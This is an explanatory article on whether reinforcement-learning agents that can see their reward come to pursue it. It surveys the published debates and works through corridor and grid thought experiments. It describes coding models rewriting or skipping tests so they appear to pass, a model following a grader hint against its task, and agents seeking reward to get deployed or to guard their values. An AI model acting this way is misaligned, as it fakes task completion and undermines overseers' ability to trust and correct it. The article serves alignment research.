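# Reward signals that an agent can see: scores, test results and grader feedback during reinforcement learning

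## What it means for an agent to see its reward

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent attempts a task many times. Another program gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and a learning algorithm then adjusts the agent so that behaviour that scored well becomes more likely. Engineers have long trained game players and robot controllers this way, and AI companies now use the same method to turn language models into chat assistants and agents that write software.

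An agent usually has no access to its reward, which only the learning algorithm needs. But a game-playing agent that sees the whole screen also sees the points counter, and a coding agent that runs a project's tests learns much of what the scoring program will later find. Some AI safety researchers worry that an agent that can see its reward will start working for the reward itself, and will continue even when a higher reward no longer means the task is done better. Others doubt that visibility makes much difference.

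### One episode of a game

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses a small grid game with rocks and diamonds. The agent pushes an object by walking into it. At each step, its reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. To simplify, suppose the agent starts at a fork, with a diamond to the left and a rock to the right. Whichever way it turns, two more steps push the object into a goal area and end the game.

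At each step the agent receives an observation, in this case a picture of the grid. Its history is everything it has observed and done so far. The policy is the trained system that maps this history to the next action. In modern agents it is a neural network that assigns a probability to each action, and the computer picks one at random according to those probabilities. If it picks "left", the next picture shows the agent beside the diamond. The picture after that shows the diamond one square further on, and the third step puts the diamond in the goal area.

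That is one episode, a single attempt at a task, from its start until no more reward can be earned. The rewards were 0, 0 and 1, and their sum, the return, is 1. A right turn would have led to a return of −1. The pictures showed the diamond reaching the goal area, but none of them showed the number 1, which went to the learning algorithm. The training reward is the number the algorithm uses to change the policy, whether or not the policy ever receives it as an input.

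### Where the reward enters the mathematics

The simplest algorithm of this kind is the policy gradient, which OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter of its Spinning Up course, derives from scratch. Write θ for the policy's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and π_θ(a | h) for the probability that the policy gives to action a after history h. Run N episodes and compute

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid h_{i,t})\; R_i$$

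where R_i is the return of episode i. Then move θ a small distance in the direction of ĝ. The term with the logarithm is the direction in which to nudge the parameters to make that action likelier after that history. The return multiplies it. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook that applies the same formula to language models, glosses the return's role as "how good was it?" A positive number makes the action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

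A policy for the fork game can have a single parameter θ and turn left with probability 1/(1+e^(−θ)). At θ = 0, it turns left half the time, and the gradient of the log-probability is 0.5 for a left turn and −0.5 for a right turn. Multiplying each gradient by the episode's reward gives 0.5 × 1 for a left turn and −0.5 × −1 for a right turn. Both products are 0.5, so the average over one episode of each is also 0.5. The later steps involve no choice and add nothing. With a step size of 0.1, θ moves to 0.05 and the chance of a left turn rises from 50% to about 51.2%. After 92 such updates, each from one left turn and one right turn, it reaches 99%.

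The reward appears in the formula once, as a weight on the update that determines which way the parameters move and how far. While acting, the policy can respond only to h. In OpenAI's sample code, for example, the function that picks an action takes only the observation as input. The program stores the rewards in a separate list, sums them at the end of the episode and uses the total as the weight.

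Ringer (2022), in *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, describes how the same process would look to the model if it were conscious. The model wakes with no memories, takes some actions, falls unconscious, and wakes again slightly altered. Ringer compares this to breeding the dogs that happen to sit on command, without ever giving a dog a biscuit, and concludes that a model's learned goal will be something other than getting more reward, since the model "doesn't even see the reward". The description is right for the usual set-up, but the conclusion depends on the model not seeing the reward, which engineers can change. A reader points out in a comment under the post that the reward value can also go to the model.

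To let the agent see its reward, the programmer appends the latest reward to the observation, so that h contains it. This does not change the weighting in the policy gradient. The probability of a whole episode is the product of the probabilities with which the environment produces each new situation and the probabilities with which the policy picks each action. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, and taking the gradient with respect to θ removes every environment term, including those for the reward display, because none of them contains θ. However, training can now reach policies that act differently after a reward of 0 than after a reward of 1, and it will favour such a policy wherever that dependence raises the return.

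In practice, programmers rarely use the raw return as the weight. They commonly count only the rewards that come after an action and subtract a baseline, which is an estimate of what the agent would have earned anyway. OpenAI's chapter proves that neither change alters the gradient on average, while both reduce noise. For language models, Lambert describes a version that uses the average score of the other answers to the same prompt as the baseline. An answer that scores 7 when the others average 8 therefore becomes less likely. So even an agent that can see its exact training reward may be unable to tell whether training will make it more or less likely to repeat what it just did.

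Many systems also train a second network to predict returns and use its predictions as the baseline. This network learns directly from the rewards and often shares parameters with the policy. Through these shared parameters, or through the ordinary updates, the policy's parameters can come to hold information about what was rewarded in the past. The policy's inputs still don't include the current episode's rewards unless someone adds them.

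### The kinds of visible signal

A visible reward signal is anything in an agent's observations, or in a language model's context, that equals the training reward or tracks it closely. In the table, a reward model is a network trained to score answers, usually from human judgements, and a grader is the program, model or person that sets the reward.

| Signal | When it reaches the agent | Match with the training reward | Can the agent change it without doing the task? |
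|---|---|---|---|
| Score on a game screen | During play, as points come in | Exact if points are the reward; loose if the designers reward something else, such as winning | Rarely, and then through a bug in the game |
| Previous reward, as an input number | One step after the action | Exact for steps already taken | Only by interfering with the program that computes it |
| Output of a test run | Whenever the agent runs the tests | Exact if the same tests set the reward, partial otherwise | Often, if it can edit the test files |
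| Written feedback from a grader | Between attempts | Approximate, since a comment has to stand in for a number | By wording that sways the grader |
| Reward-model score | After a finished answer | Close, before penalties and baselines | By answers that the reward model overrates |
| Statement in the prompt of how grading works | Before the first action | Only as good as the statement is true | No |

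Timing matters because seeing a signal can influence only the actions that follow. In the standard procedure that Lambert describes, the language model writes its whole answer and the reward model scores it afterwards. If the episode is one answer long, showing the model its score would change nothing, because no actions remain. The score becomes a visible signal only when the designer puts it into the context for another attempt in the same episode. The same is true of a grader's written comments. The statement in the prompt differs in that it gives the agent the rule and leaves it to predict the result, but it is the only signal on the list that can influence the first action.

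Showing an agent its past rewards can help it learn what is rewarded. Everitt and colleagues model an agent that does not know its reward function at the outset. Each decision after the first may depend on earlier rewards as well as on earlier situations and actions. If nobody has told the agent in the grid game whether diamonds or rocks count, it finds out from the reward after its first delivery.

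A signal in the prompt can clearly contradict the task. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked a model for an odd number while a stray block of metadata described a grader that rewarded even ones. In a transcript they chose as an illustration, a late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 model (a copy saved late in training) gave an even number.

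A reward signal on a game screen is harder for an agent to change than one in a folder of code, though not impossible. Everitt and colleagues mention a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves, which a capable agent could in principle use to set its own score. Models have already interfered with signals in code. Højmark and colleagues examined two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks scored by unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code gives the right output. Both models had learned to edit the test files.

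### Conditioning on a signal and pursuing it

An agent conditions on a signal if it acts differently when the signal differs, for whatever reason. Suppose a coding agent has to write a function that sorts dates. It runs the tests, three fail, and it repairs the function. If all the tests had passed, it would have stopped. Its behaviour depends on the test output, as any careful programmer's would, and this is no evidence that it has any goal other than writing a function that sorts dates.

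An agent pursues a signal if it chooses actions because they will make the signal favourable, even if the task is left undone. Suppose the same agent cannot get the function to work. It finds the file that prints "passed", rewrites it to always print "passed", and leaves the dates unsorted. The agent made this edit because of its effect on the test output.

An agent conditions on a signal it has already received if its policy gives different probabilities to its next actions when only that signal in its history changes. Pursuing a signal means acting to obtain one that has not yet arrived. For example, an agent could rewrite the test file before running a single test. An agent that fixes its code until the tests pass might be aiming at working code or at the word "passed". Its behaviour is the same in both cases, so specially designed experiments are needed to tell them apart.

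### Reward-seeking, reward hacking and reward tampering

An agent can pursue a reward signal only if there is one, but reward-seeking is broader. Højmark and colleagues define it as basing one's behaviour on what one believes the grader rewards. Their graders include the reward models used in training, the scoring programs used in evaluations and the monitors that watch a model once it is in use. A model may seek approval as an end in itself, or to avoid modification and so protect some other aim. They treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree that can vary with the setting, so a model might act on what pleases users in ordinary chat and reason about graders on tasks that resemble its training. They measure whether a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change. A model can hold these beliefs without seeing any reward signal, and the beliefs can be false.

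Højmark and colleagues' definition requires the model to represent a grader, a reward signal or some process of oversight. A game agent that uses the points counter to choose its actions is a borderline case, and they concede that the boundary is not sharp.

Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way that the designers did not intend, whatever the agent's reasons. In a well-known example, an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to circle endlessly and crash into targets for points instead of finishing the race. The agent could learn this without any concept of reward, because circling scored well and training therefore made it more likely. The blog post *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives a coding example, in which a model with a habit of marking difficult tests to be skipped can do so every time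 without reasoning about how anyone scores it.

Reward-seeking also does not imply reward hacking. If the grader rewards exactly what the designers want, a reward-seeker that understands the grader will do exactly that. It will show no reward hacking, and its behaviour during training may be indistinguishable from that of a model that cares about the task. Højmark and colleagues do expect models with sophisticated and varied hacks to be more likely to be reward-seekers, but a single hack is weak evidence of a model's motive.

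Reward tampering is a narrower category still, and means changing the process that computes or reports the reward. Everitt and colleagues divide it into influencing the reward function itself, such as by rewriting its source code or corrupting the feedback that trains it, and influencing the information the function receives about the world. They exclude gaming a reward function, so the boat going in circles is hacking without tampering, because it exploited the scoring rule without changing it. The agent that rewrote the test file did tamper, but the edit can raise its reward only if the training program runs the edited copy. If the program runs its own copy, which the agent can't access, the agent sees "passed" but its training reward is still zero.

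## The argument that a visible reward becomes a goal

*Utility ≠ Reward*, a September 2019 essay by Vlad Mikulik, argues that a system trained to score well on a measure need not aim at that measure. Evolution selected humans for replication, yet hardly anyone cares about replication for its own sake. If people did, far more would donate sperm or eggs. Mikulik imagined an agent rewarded for reaching the exit of a maze, where the exit door always happens to be red. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects, the agent might skilfully seek out the red objects.

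Mikulik argued partly from the usual set-up, in which the policy chooses its actions without receiving the reward, and wrote that "one cannot be pursuing something one has no direct access to". A reader asked in the comments what would happen if the agent did have access. The reader compared this to humans having a small light in the corner of the eye that turns on whenever they do something that increases the number or fitness of their descendants.

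The reader expected the light to give an agent a better sense of which things were promising, though the agent would still have to make its own plans for difficult tasks unless rewards came very often. The reader also expected the agent to become motivated by the light itself. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could hardly make them care about it directly. If they had had such a light, they might have come to want the light on, and found out only later that a physical process calculated when to switch it on. An agent in that position would be more likely to tamper with the process.

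A commenter in a related thread made the converse guess: if agents have no direct access to the reward for each step during training, they seem less likely to become reward-maximisers. Neither commenter had an experiment to point to. Spelled out, their reasoning needs five premises:

1. A policy can aim only at something it can represent.
2. A visible reward is cheap to represent, and accurate.
3. Acting on it raises the return.
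4. Training therefore strengthens the policy's dependence on it.
5. Dependence on the signal turns into pursuit of it.

Everything before the final premise could be true of an agent that merely uses the signal, as a careful programmer uses test results.

### Representing a reward without seeing it

A policy needs a concept of reward to pursue it, but it doesn't need to observe the reward, so Mikulik's remark about direct access is too strong. People likewise pursue things they will never observe, such as a good reputation after their death. A language model can get the concept from its training text, which includes plenty about reinforcement learning, so hiding the reward doesn't stop the model from aiming for it. An agent that has only seen grids of rocks and diamonds may need a display of the reward to form anything like this concept.

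In the comments on Ringer's post, readers argued over the description of a model that wakes with no memories. One said a human brain is no different, since experience alters it from moment to moment too. Another answered that a brain remembers its earlier thoughts and actions, while in Ringer's set-up a model's earlier outputs affect the later model only through the reward and the update, which is a much noisier channel. Ringer agreed that the description does not cover every system and gave the example of decision transformers, which take a reward figure as an input.

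Another reader defended the comparison with dog training that Ringer had rejected. The biscuit never reaches the dog's brain, but its taste sets off a chemical signal that changes the brain, much as an update changes a network. But the dog can also perceive and remember the biscuit, and a reward display lets an agent do the same with its reward. Even this doesn't settle what the agent will want. Yet another reader pointed out that a trained dog keeps sitting on command long after the biscuits stop, so it can't have been sitting only for biscuits.

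### Cheap and accurate compared with what

A network only has to read one number to represent a displayed reward, whereas representing "a diamond is in the goal area" requires it to pick out objects and places in a picture. If the displayed number is the training reward, it is accurate by construction.

But other targets may be just as easy to learn and just as accurate during training. Alex Turner makes this point in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the best-known case against expecting trained agents to aim at reward. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then selection for reward is equally selection for reaching the goal and for reaching red things. Adding a display to Mikulik's maze would add one more candidate. The candidates can be told apart only in situations where some of them no longer match the reward.

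Commenters on Turner's essay disputed how often they fail. Lukas Finnveden argued that there may always be small gaps between the reward and any other sensible target. If people rate an AI's answers, for instance, the AI can almost always score slightly higher by working out which answer they will rate highest than by working out which answer is best. Paul Christiano, who helped to develop training from human feedback, thought an agent would learn to want the task instead of the reward only if the two matched perfectly in practice, which he called "an extremely strong condition". Steve Byrnes replied that training can sometimes favour a policy that earns slightly less reward, for example because of regularisation, which pushes training towards some kinds of solution over others.

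Suppose the one-parameter policy from the fork game now chooses between aiming at the task, which earns 0.995 on average, and aiming at the reward, which earns 1. The baseline is the midpoint, 0.9975, and the step size is still 0.1. If each update averages one episode of each kind, θ moves by 0.000125 per update, compared with 0.05 in the fork game. The policy needs about 37,000 updates to reach a 99% chance of aiming at the reward, whereas it needed 92 to reach 99% in the fork game. Finnveden's small gaps can therefore decide the outcome, but only over a long training run in which no stronger influence moves the policy the other way. Larger gaps, such as those left by badly written tests, would change the policy much faster.

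### When a past reward helps

Commenters in the 2019 thread pressed hardest on whether an agent could use the light. One asked how anyone would compute what it should show, since whether joining a start-up raises your fitness depends a lot on what you do after you join. The reader who had proposed the light answered that for an artificial agent it would simply show the reward from the environment. That would tell the agent how much reward it had received so far, but not whether its latest decision was a good one.

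The questioner then raised the problem of rewards that arrive only at the end of an episode. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, gets a reward of zero on every move until the last. The questioner had been surprised to learn that AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II player, also got its reward only at the end of each game. As a solution, the questioner suggested joining several episodes into one long one, so that the agent sees the results of earlier games while it plays later ones.

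Even a reward that arrives in time helps only if it bears on what to do next. Let r be the latest displayed reward, h the rest of the agent's history, and Q(h, r, a) the further return that the agent can expect if it takes action a and then acts as well as possible. At that moment, the display is worth

$$\mathbb{E}_{r\mid h}\big[\max_a Q(h,r,a)\big]\;-\;\max_a\,\mathbb{E}_{r\mid h}\big[Q(h,r,a)\big]$$

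The left-hand term is the expected return of an agent that sees r before choosing, and the right-hand term is the expected return of an agent that chooses without seeing it. The difference is never negative, and it is zero whenever the same action is best for every possible r.

Suppose that in each game either diamonds earn 1 and rocks −1, or the reverse, with equal probability. The agent has just delivered a diamond and has one delivery left. If its score is displayed, it knows which object earns 1 and can be sure of earning 1 on the last delivery. Without the display, its expected reward is 0 whichever object it picks, so the display raises its expected reward by 1. If diamonds earn 1 in every game, training has already built that fact into the policy, so the agent could have predicted the score and the display doesn't raise its expected reward.

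Joining episodes changes this only if the games share something the agent doesn't know in advance, such as an opponent with a fixed weakness. An agent that wins the first game then has reason to repeat its opening in the second.

The formula assumes an agent that makes perfect use of its history. A real network has limited capacity and may read a number more easily than it can work out the same fact from a picture, so it may learn to use a display that adds no new information. But the premise that acting on the signal raises the return is clearly true only for some tasks. It holds best when tasks vary, feedback comes early and the agent has to discover what earns reward.

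### Turner's objection

Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward, whether or not it explicitly represents reward. Turner thinks deep reinforcement learning will not generally produce agents like this, because reward strengthens the computations that led to it. When you enjoy a slice of pizza, the reward strengthens the thoughts that led you to it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby", and strengthens thoughts about reward only if you were having them. In the same way, an agent that earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin gets better at noticing rubbish and picking it up. If it later learns that a button delivers its reward, nothing in its past training gives it a reason to press the button.

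Turner argues that an agent wouldn't think about reward from the start. An agent that works in a blue room could equally well come to think "if I put this away, the wall will be blue", and nobody expects that.

The comparison with a blue wall fails when the agent can see its reward. The wall is blue whether the agent succeeds or not, so no update can favour a policy for attending to it. A displayed reward differs between success and failure, and a policy that reads it is already computing something about reward when the update is applied. The update will strengthen that computation only if reading the reward led to better actions, so this reply to Turner works only for tasks in which past reward helps the agent choose better actions.

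Turner also appeals to evolution, which selected for genetic fitness without producing people who try to maximise it. This refutes any general inference from "training selected for X" to "the agent wants X". But it is weak evidence about visible rewards, because no human ancestor could see a fitness score, whereas the indicator light lets the agent see its reward. The closest thing people have to the light is probably pleasure. Turner suspects that most people, unless they were very hungry, would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure, but admits to not knowing how pleasure relates to the brain's reward signal. If pleasure is a fair comparison, it suggests that agents will care about a visible reward to some degree but will still care about other things too.

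Christiano replied that once a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to lead to reward will tend to outperform trying to complete the task, so gradient descent will tend to select the reward-seeking policy. Turner answered that such an agent might also foresee how an update would change it. It could pass up a highly rewarding object because taking the reward would alter its goals, much as people avoid a vice they expect to become a habit. Jacob Cannell found this combination odd, because an agent that can predict its future updates can also predict its future rewards. He expected it to take the reward unless something else stopped it.

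In September 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, in which the agent acts without first simulating the consequences in a learned model of the world. The formula in the previous section belongs to this family. The limit excludes agents that search for plans with high predicted reward, and Turner accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as a maximiser of reward, would pursue reward above all else. One critic complained that the limit excuses Turner too easily, because the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose account of reinforcement learning Turner had attacked, was explicitly discussing other algorithms.

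The original essay also left open what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model. In 2025 Turner conceded that this matters, because pretraining allows thoughts about reward very early and training from human feedback "may well reinforce such thoughts". This makes the blue-wall comparison much weaker for language models, whether or not they are shown their reward.

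### Goals in the weights and goals that point at the input

The premises so far support at most the conclusion that an agent will condition its behaviour on its reward. Whether it also pursues the reward depends on the form its goal takes. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) distinguishes two possibilities. In internalisation, training writes the goal into the network's weights. In modelling, the network learns about the objective from its inputs, as it learns other facts about the world, and its goal refers to whatever those inputs indicate.

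Two hypothetical agents play a grid game that displays their reward. One has internalised the goal of getting diamonds into the goal area, and the other wants to make the displayed number rise. As long as diamonds earn points, both push diamonds. If the designers start rewarding rocks instead and stop updating the agents' policies, the first agent keeps pushing diamonds even though the display repeatedly shows −1, while the second soon switches to rocks.

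Hubinger proposed a similar experiment, in which the displayed reward changes after training. But switching to rocks is not enough to show that an agent pursues a high number. A third kind of agent, whose goal is to deliver whichever objects the designers want, would also switch, because it treats the display as evidence of what they want. It behaves differently from the agent that wants a high number only when it can change the number without delivering anything.

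Displaying the reward makes it easier for an agent to learn a goal that points to something, because the display is a definite target. It also lets one goal serve many tasks. "Make the number rise" covers diamonds, mazes and sorting dates, whereas an agent that internalises its goals needs a separate criterion for each. Turner's essay allows for something like this. When an agent trains on a broad range of tasks, each task strengthens its own narrow habits, but all of them might strengthen thinking about reward.

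Wanting the number to rise simplifies the network less than it seems to, however, because the network still has to encode the knowledge that diamonds raise it. For a single task with fixed rules, wanting diamonds is simpler, and that goal works from the first move, before any number has appeared. Hubinger thought the answer depended heavily on whether networks tend to encode goals explicitly or by reference to their model of the world, a question nobody knew how to formalise.

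It is also unclear what exactly the goal refers to. A commenter under Mikulik's essay distinguished the objective that shaped an animal from the brain mechanism that produces pleasure. Rats will stimulate their own pleasure circuits if they can, but they don't try to convince themselves that they have left many descendants. Similarly, an agent could want the number on its screen to be high without caring about the number that the learning algorithm uses. The two numbers are equal during training, so the difference doesn't affect the agent's behaviour there.

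Dependence on a reward signal is therefore not enough to make an agent pursue it. One possibility is that pursuit earns more reward during training. If a coding agent can edit the test files and the edited tests set its reward, updates will favour the edit over honest failure. If pursuit never earns extra reward, an agent that only uses the signal gets the same return as one that pursues it, and the policy gradient favours neither. The outcome then depends on where training started and which solutions are easiest for the network to learn.

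The agent also has to try the rewarded action before training can strengthen it. Textbook theorems guarantee that some algorithms reach a reward-maximising policy, but Turner points out that they assume the agent explores everything, and that a real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. Turner adds that an agent that already cares about tidying up has a reason to leave the reward button alone, since pressing it would turn it into an agent that no longer tidies. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, remarks that such an agent might still want control of the button to stop anyone using it to change its values, which could look a lot like pursuing reward from the outside.

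### What selection implies for a display

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, propose a way to predict which motivations training would favour. They treat an AI's behaviour as the product of many cognitive patterns, which are computations inside the AI that affect what it does. A pattern has more influence the more the AI's actions depend on it, and training selects a pattern when its influence grows. To predict how a motivation would fare, they draw a causal graph that runs from the AI's actions, through results such as passed tests, to the reward and then to the motivation's influence in deployment. Their rule of thumb is that "seeking correlates of being selected is selected for".

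In one example, which is very close to a visible reward, an AI wants a high reward number in the log files, where the training program stores a copy of the reward. If the AI edits the log and leaves the real reward unchanged, it gains no influence. If its best option is to pass the tests, the log entry and the real reward both go up, and training strengthens the wish for a high log entry.

A display is a copy in the same sense. As long as the agent can raise the displayed number only by doing what earns real reward, an agent that wants a high number does as well in training as one that wants the reward itself. Training with a tamper-proof display therefore doesn't remove the desire for a high number, which stays hidden until the agent works somewhere it can edit the display. If the agent could edit the display during training but not the separate reward it was trained on, any agent that edited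 the display and neglected the task would earn little reward. Training would then weaken the habit of chasing the display, though not the aim of getting the real reward.

Wanting reward is only one of the motivations that score well under this model. An AI with an unrelated long-term aim may seek reward in training so that it is deployed and can pursue that aim. A patchwork of narrow habits can score just as well if it covers every training task. All of these can earn the maximum reward, so which one develops depends partly on what networks learn most easily. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that simplicity may favour a single general motivation and speed may favour narrow habits. When an agent has no habit for a new task but can tell what would score well, training strengthens the general motivation. A reward display that looks the same in every task would presumably make that motivation simpler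 still.

They don't expect training to reach the maximum in practice. Many current language models probably finish reinforcement learning without picking up reward hacks that training would have favoured, because they never tried them. The behavioral selection model is also less reliable if early accidents shape the rest of training. For example, if graders catch and penalise an AI a few times for one hack, it may never try a subtler version that would have earned reward. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that the model omits the effect of an AI's reflection on its own motives. Such reflection might lead an AI to stop wanting a higher score.

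The classic reward-seeker wants a high reward in the current episode. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that some similar motivations are at least comparably plausible and carry different risks. Mallen and Shlegeris describe one of these, an AI that seeks influence over its own future behaviour. If developers openly offer a high reward for doing something harmful, a classic reward-seeker would accept, but this AI may refuse because accepting would show developers a tendency they would then try to remove.

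## Telling use of a reward signal from pursuit of it

Many motivations can lead an agent to earn full reward in training, so its training record may not show how it uses a reward display. Suppose an agent starts each episode in the middle of a corridor seven squares long. A coin worth 1 point lies at the right end. Whenever the agent takes the coin, a new one appears there after the agent returns to the middle. The agent also sees a display of the reward from the previous step. A switch at the left end does nothing during training. An episode lasts 24 steps, so an agent that keeps walking three steps right and three steps back collects four coins.

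At least four policies walk exactly this route:

- An ignoring policy turns back when it sees the end of the corridor. The display has no effect on it.
- A landmark policy walks right until the display reads 1, then takes three steps left and starts again. It uses the display to tell where it is. A policy could use the display as a clock in much the same way, by counting the 1s to tell how much of the episode has gone.
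- A feedback policy goes right on its first trip and checks the display when it reaches the end. After a 1 it goes to the same end on the next trip, and after a 0 it tries the other end. It uses the display to find out which trips earn reward.
- A pursuing policy heads for whichever end it expects to turn the display to 1. It revises this expectation after each trip just as the feedback policy does, but it takes the coin only because of what the coin does to the display.

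Agents can perform some tasks well when reward is their only feedback from the environment. Byrd, Blevins and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as Observation*, trained policies whose only inputs were their own past actions and the rewards that followed. In one task, the policy moves a point to a target and the reward falls with distance, so the policy can work out its position from how the reward changes as it moves. In a car-racing task, the car should carry on while the reward stays high and steer when it drops. The reward-only policies reached 95% of the performance of full-state policies in the point task, 70% in car racing and 66% at balancing a pole on a cart. The method needs an informative reward at nearly every step, so it would fail in the corridor, where the reward is 0 until the agent reaches the coin.

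The racing policy sometimes left the centre of the track to get more information from the reward before it corrected its course. It acted to obtain a signal, but apparently for the information in it rather than for a high number. But a policy that pursued a high total reward for the whole race would also leave the centre briefly, at a lower reward, to find out where the track was. An experimenter would have to show the agent a false reward to distinguish between these explanations.

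### The side-channel proposal

Hubinger (2019), in *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, proposed an experiment of this kind called "reward side-channels". The experimenter trains an agent whose observations include the reward for its previous step, then alters the displayed reward at test time and measures how far the agent keeps optimising the original reward and how far it switches to the altered one. The agent's network should have a memory so that it can add up rewards over several steps if that helps.

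Two other agents serve as comparisons. One never sees a reward, so it can't have learned to rely on a display. Before each move, the other sees the reward that every available action would bring, so it could choose the action with the highest reward. This forecast wouldn't guide it all the way down the corridor, though, because the reward shown is 0 in both directions until the agent is next to the coin.

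In the comments, Hubinger interpreted the possible outcomes using the distinction between internalisation and modelling. An agent that has purely internalised its goal should either do badly on both rewards, or do well on the old one and badly on the new one. An agent whose goal purely refers to the display should do badly on the old reward and well on the new one. Hubinger called this second result "the interesting case" and wanted to know which circumstances produce it.

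That result would still not establish the agent's motive. In Hubinger's account, a network may also optimise the objective only to avoid being changed by training. Such a network would also follow the new number, as long as it took that number for the real objective.

Hubinger also suggested adding noise to the displayed reward, passing it through a randomly initialised neural network, or making the agent work to see it. These variations would test how accurate and easy to obtain a signal has to be before an agent relies on it.

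No published study appears to have run the full experiment, but several have each covered part of it. Researchers have altered the on-screen score in the video game Amidar and the rewards in language models' prompts, and Højmark and colleagues altered what models believed about their graders.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar experiment that left the reward display unaltered. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that it didn't know at first. It gained reward for each correct sphere, lost reward for each wrong one, and observed its past reward. During training, a partner that knew the order often led the way, and the agent learned to follow it. In the test, the experimenters replaced this partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed the new partner too and did far worse than a random policy, although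 its observations included the negative rewards.

In this test the agent behaved like the policy that ignores the display. Its partner had always been right in training, so the display seldom added anything to what the partner's path already showed. The result shows that an agent can neglect a visible reward even when using it would help. But the display was accurate throughout, so the test doesn't show how the agent would have responded to a false one.

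### Altering the display in the corridor

Suppose the experimenter stops training the corridor agents and alters the display, while the coin is still worth 1 point. The display can go blank, show 0 or 1 at random with equal probability, or swap 0 and 1. The experimenter can also connect the switch. The display then reads 1 while the agent stands on the left-hand end, although standing there earns no reward. In one version, the experimenter first puts the agent on the switch once, so that it sees the 1. In another, the agent also knows that the switch changes only the display. The table shows how many of the four possible coins each policy collects.

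| Test | Ignoring | Landmark | Feedback | Pursuing | Policies the test fails to separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank display | 4 | 1, then waits at the right-hand end | 4 | 4 | Ignoring, feedback and pursuing |
| Random display | 4 | Few, because it turns back at random | 2.5 on average | 2.5 on average | Feedback and pursuing |
| Inverted display | 4 | 0, stuck at the left-hand end | 1, then goes left | 1, then goes left | Feedback and pursuing |
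| Switch connected, agent has seen the 1 | 4 | 4 | 0, goes left | 0, goes left | Ignoring and landmark; feedback and pursuing |
| Switch connected, agent knows it pays nothing | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0, goes left | Ignoring, landmark and feedback |

With a blank display, the feedback and pursuing policies have no reason to change direction, so they keep going right. But if the network receives a 0 in place of the missing number, both policies alternate between the two ends and collect two coins. With a random display, they go right on the first trip and have an even chance of going right on each of the other three, which gives an average of 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 coins. The landmark policy reaches the coin on its first attempt only if the display reads 0 three times in a row, which has a one in eight chance of happening.

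Inverting the display is a poor choice for Hubinger's experiment, at least in this corridor, because a policy that isn't pursuing the reward outscores one that is. The inverted display reads 1 after every step on which the agent takes no coin. With a 1 displayed at the start, the landmark policy walks left and gets stuck against the wall, so it scores 24 out of 24 on the new reward. The pursuing policy takes one coin before it adapts and scores 23.

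The new reward should be hard to earn by accident. The experimenter could make the display read 1 only when the agent arrives at the left-hand end. The landmark policy would then take one coin, wait at the right-hand end and fail on both rewards, while the ignoring policy would keep collecting coins. The feedback and pursuing policies would each take one coin and then make three trips to the left. By Hubinger's criterion, both have a goal that refers to the display. That may be the right answer to Hubinger's question about where goals are stored, but it doesn't distinguish using the reward signal from pursuing it.

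The switch distinguishes the pursuing policy from the feedback policy only when the agent knows that the switch changes the display and nothing else. Without a demonstration, both policies keep walking right, since the pursuing policy doesn't know what the switch does. After a demonstration, the pursuing policy goes left, but so does the feedback policy, because it takes the 1 as evidence that trips to the left earn reward.

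An experimenter can tell a language model this in its prompt, though the model may not believe it. A game agent would have to learn it some other way. More training with the switch connected would weaken any habit of pursuing the display, which could remove the behaviour the experimenter wanted to test for.

Even a well-informed agent can pass this test while pursuing reward. An agent that wants the real training reward, and doesn't care about the display, knows that the switch earns no reward and takes four coins. To detect that pursuit, the experimenter would have to convince the agent that coins no longer earn reward, then see whether it still collects them.

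### Guaranteeing the outcome

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a more general test of what an agent is acting for. Under its definition, an agent intends an outcome if a different action would be just as good for the agent once that action was guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow, so she would stop if they were certain to grow anyway. An experimenter can test an agent whose aims nobody can inspect by guaranteeing the outcome and watching whether the agent changes its behaviour.

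They apply this test to agents trained on CoinRun, a video game whose levels normally have a coin at the far right. When experimenters put the coin directly in front of an agent trained on those levels, it carried on to the end of the level. Getting the coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many places did not head for the end of the level when the coin was directly in front of it, so by this test it intended to get the coin.

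The matching test in the corridor fixes the display at 1. A pursuing policy that understands this has no reason to walk to the coin, while a feedback policy that checks the display only at the ends sees a 1 on the right and keeps going there. But the pursuing policy has no reason to stand still either, and might keep walking to the coin out of habit. So Ward and colleagues have to assume that an agent drops a course of action once an alternative does equally well. They also assume that the agent would act optimally after any change the experimenter made, and that the agent and the experimenter understand the situation in the same way.

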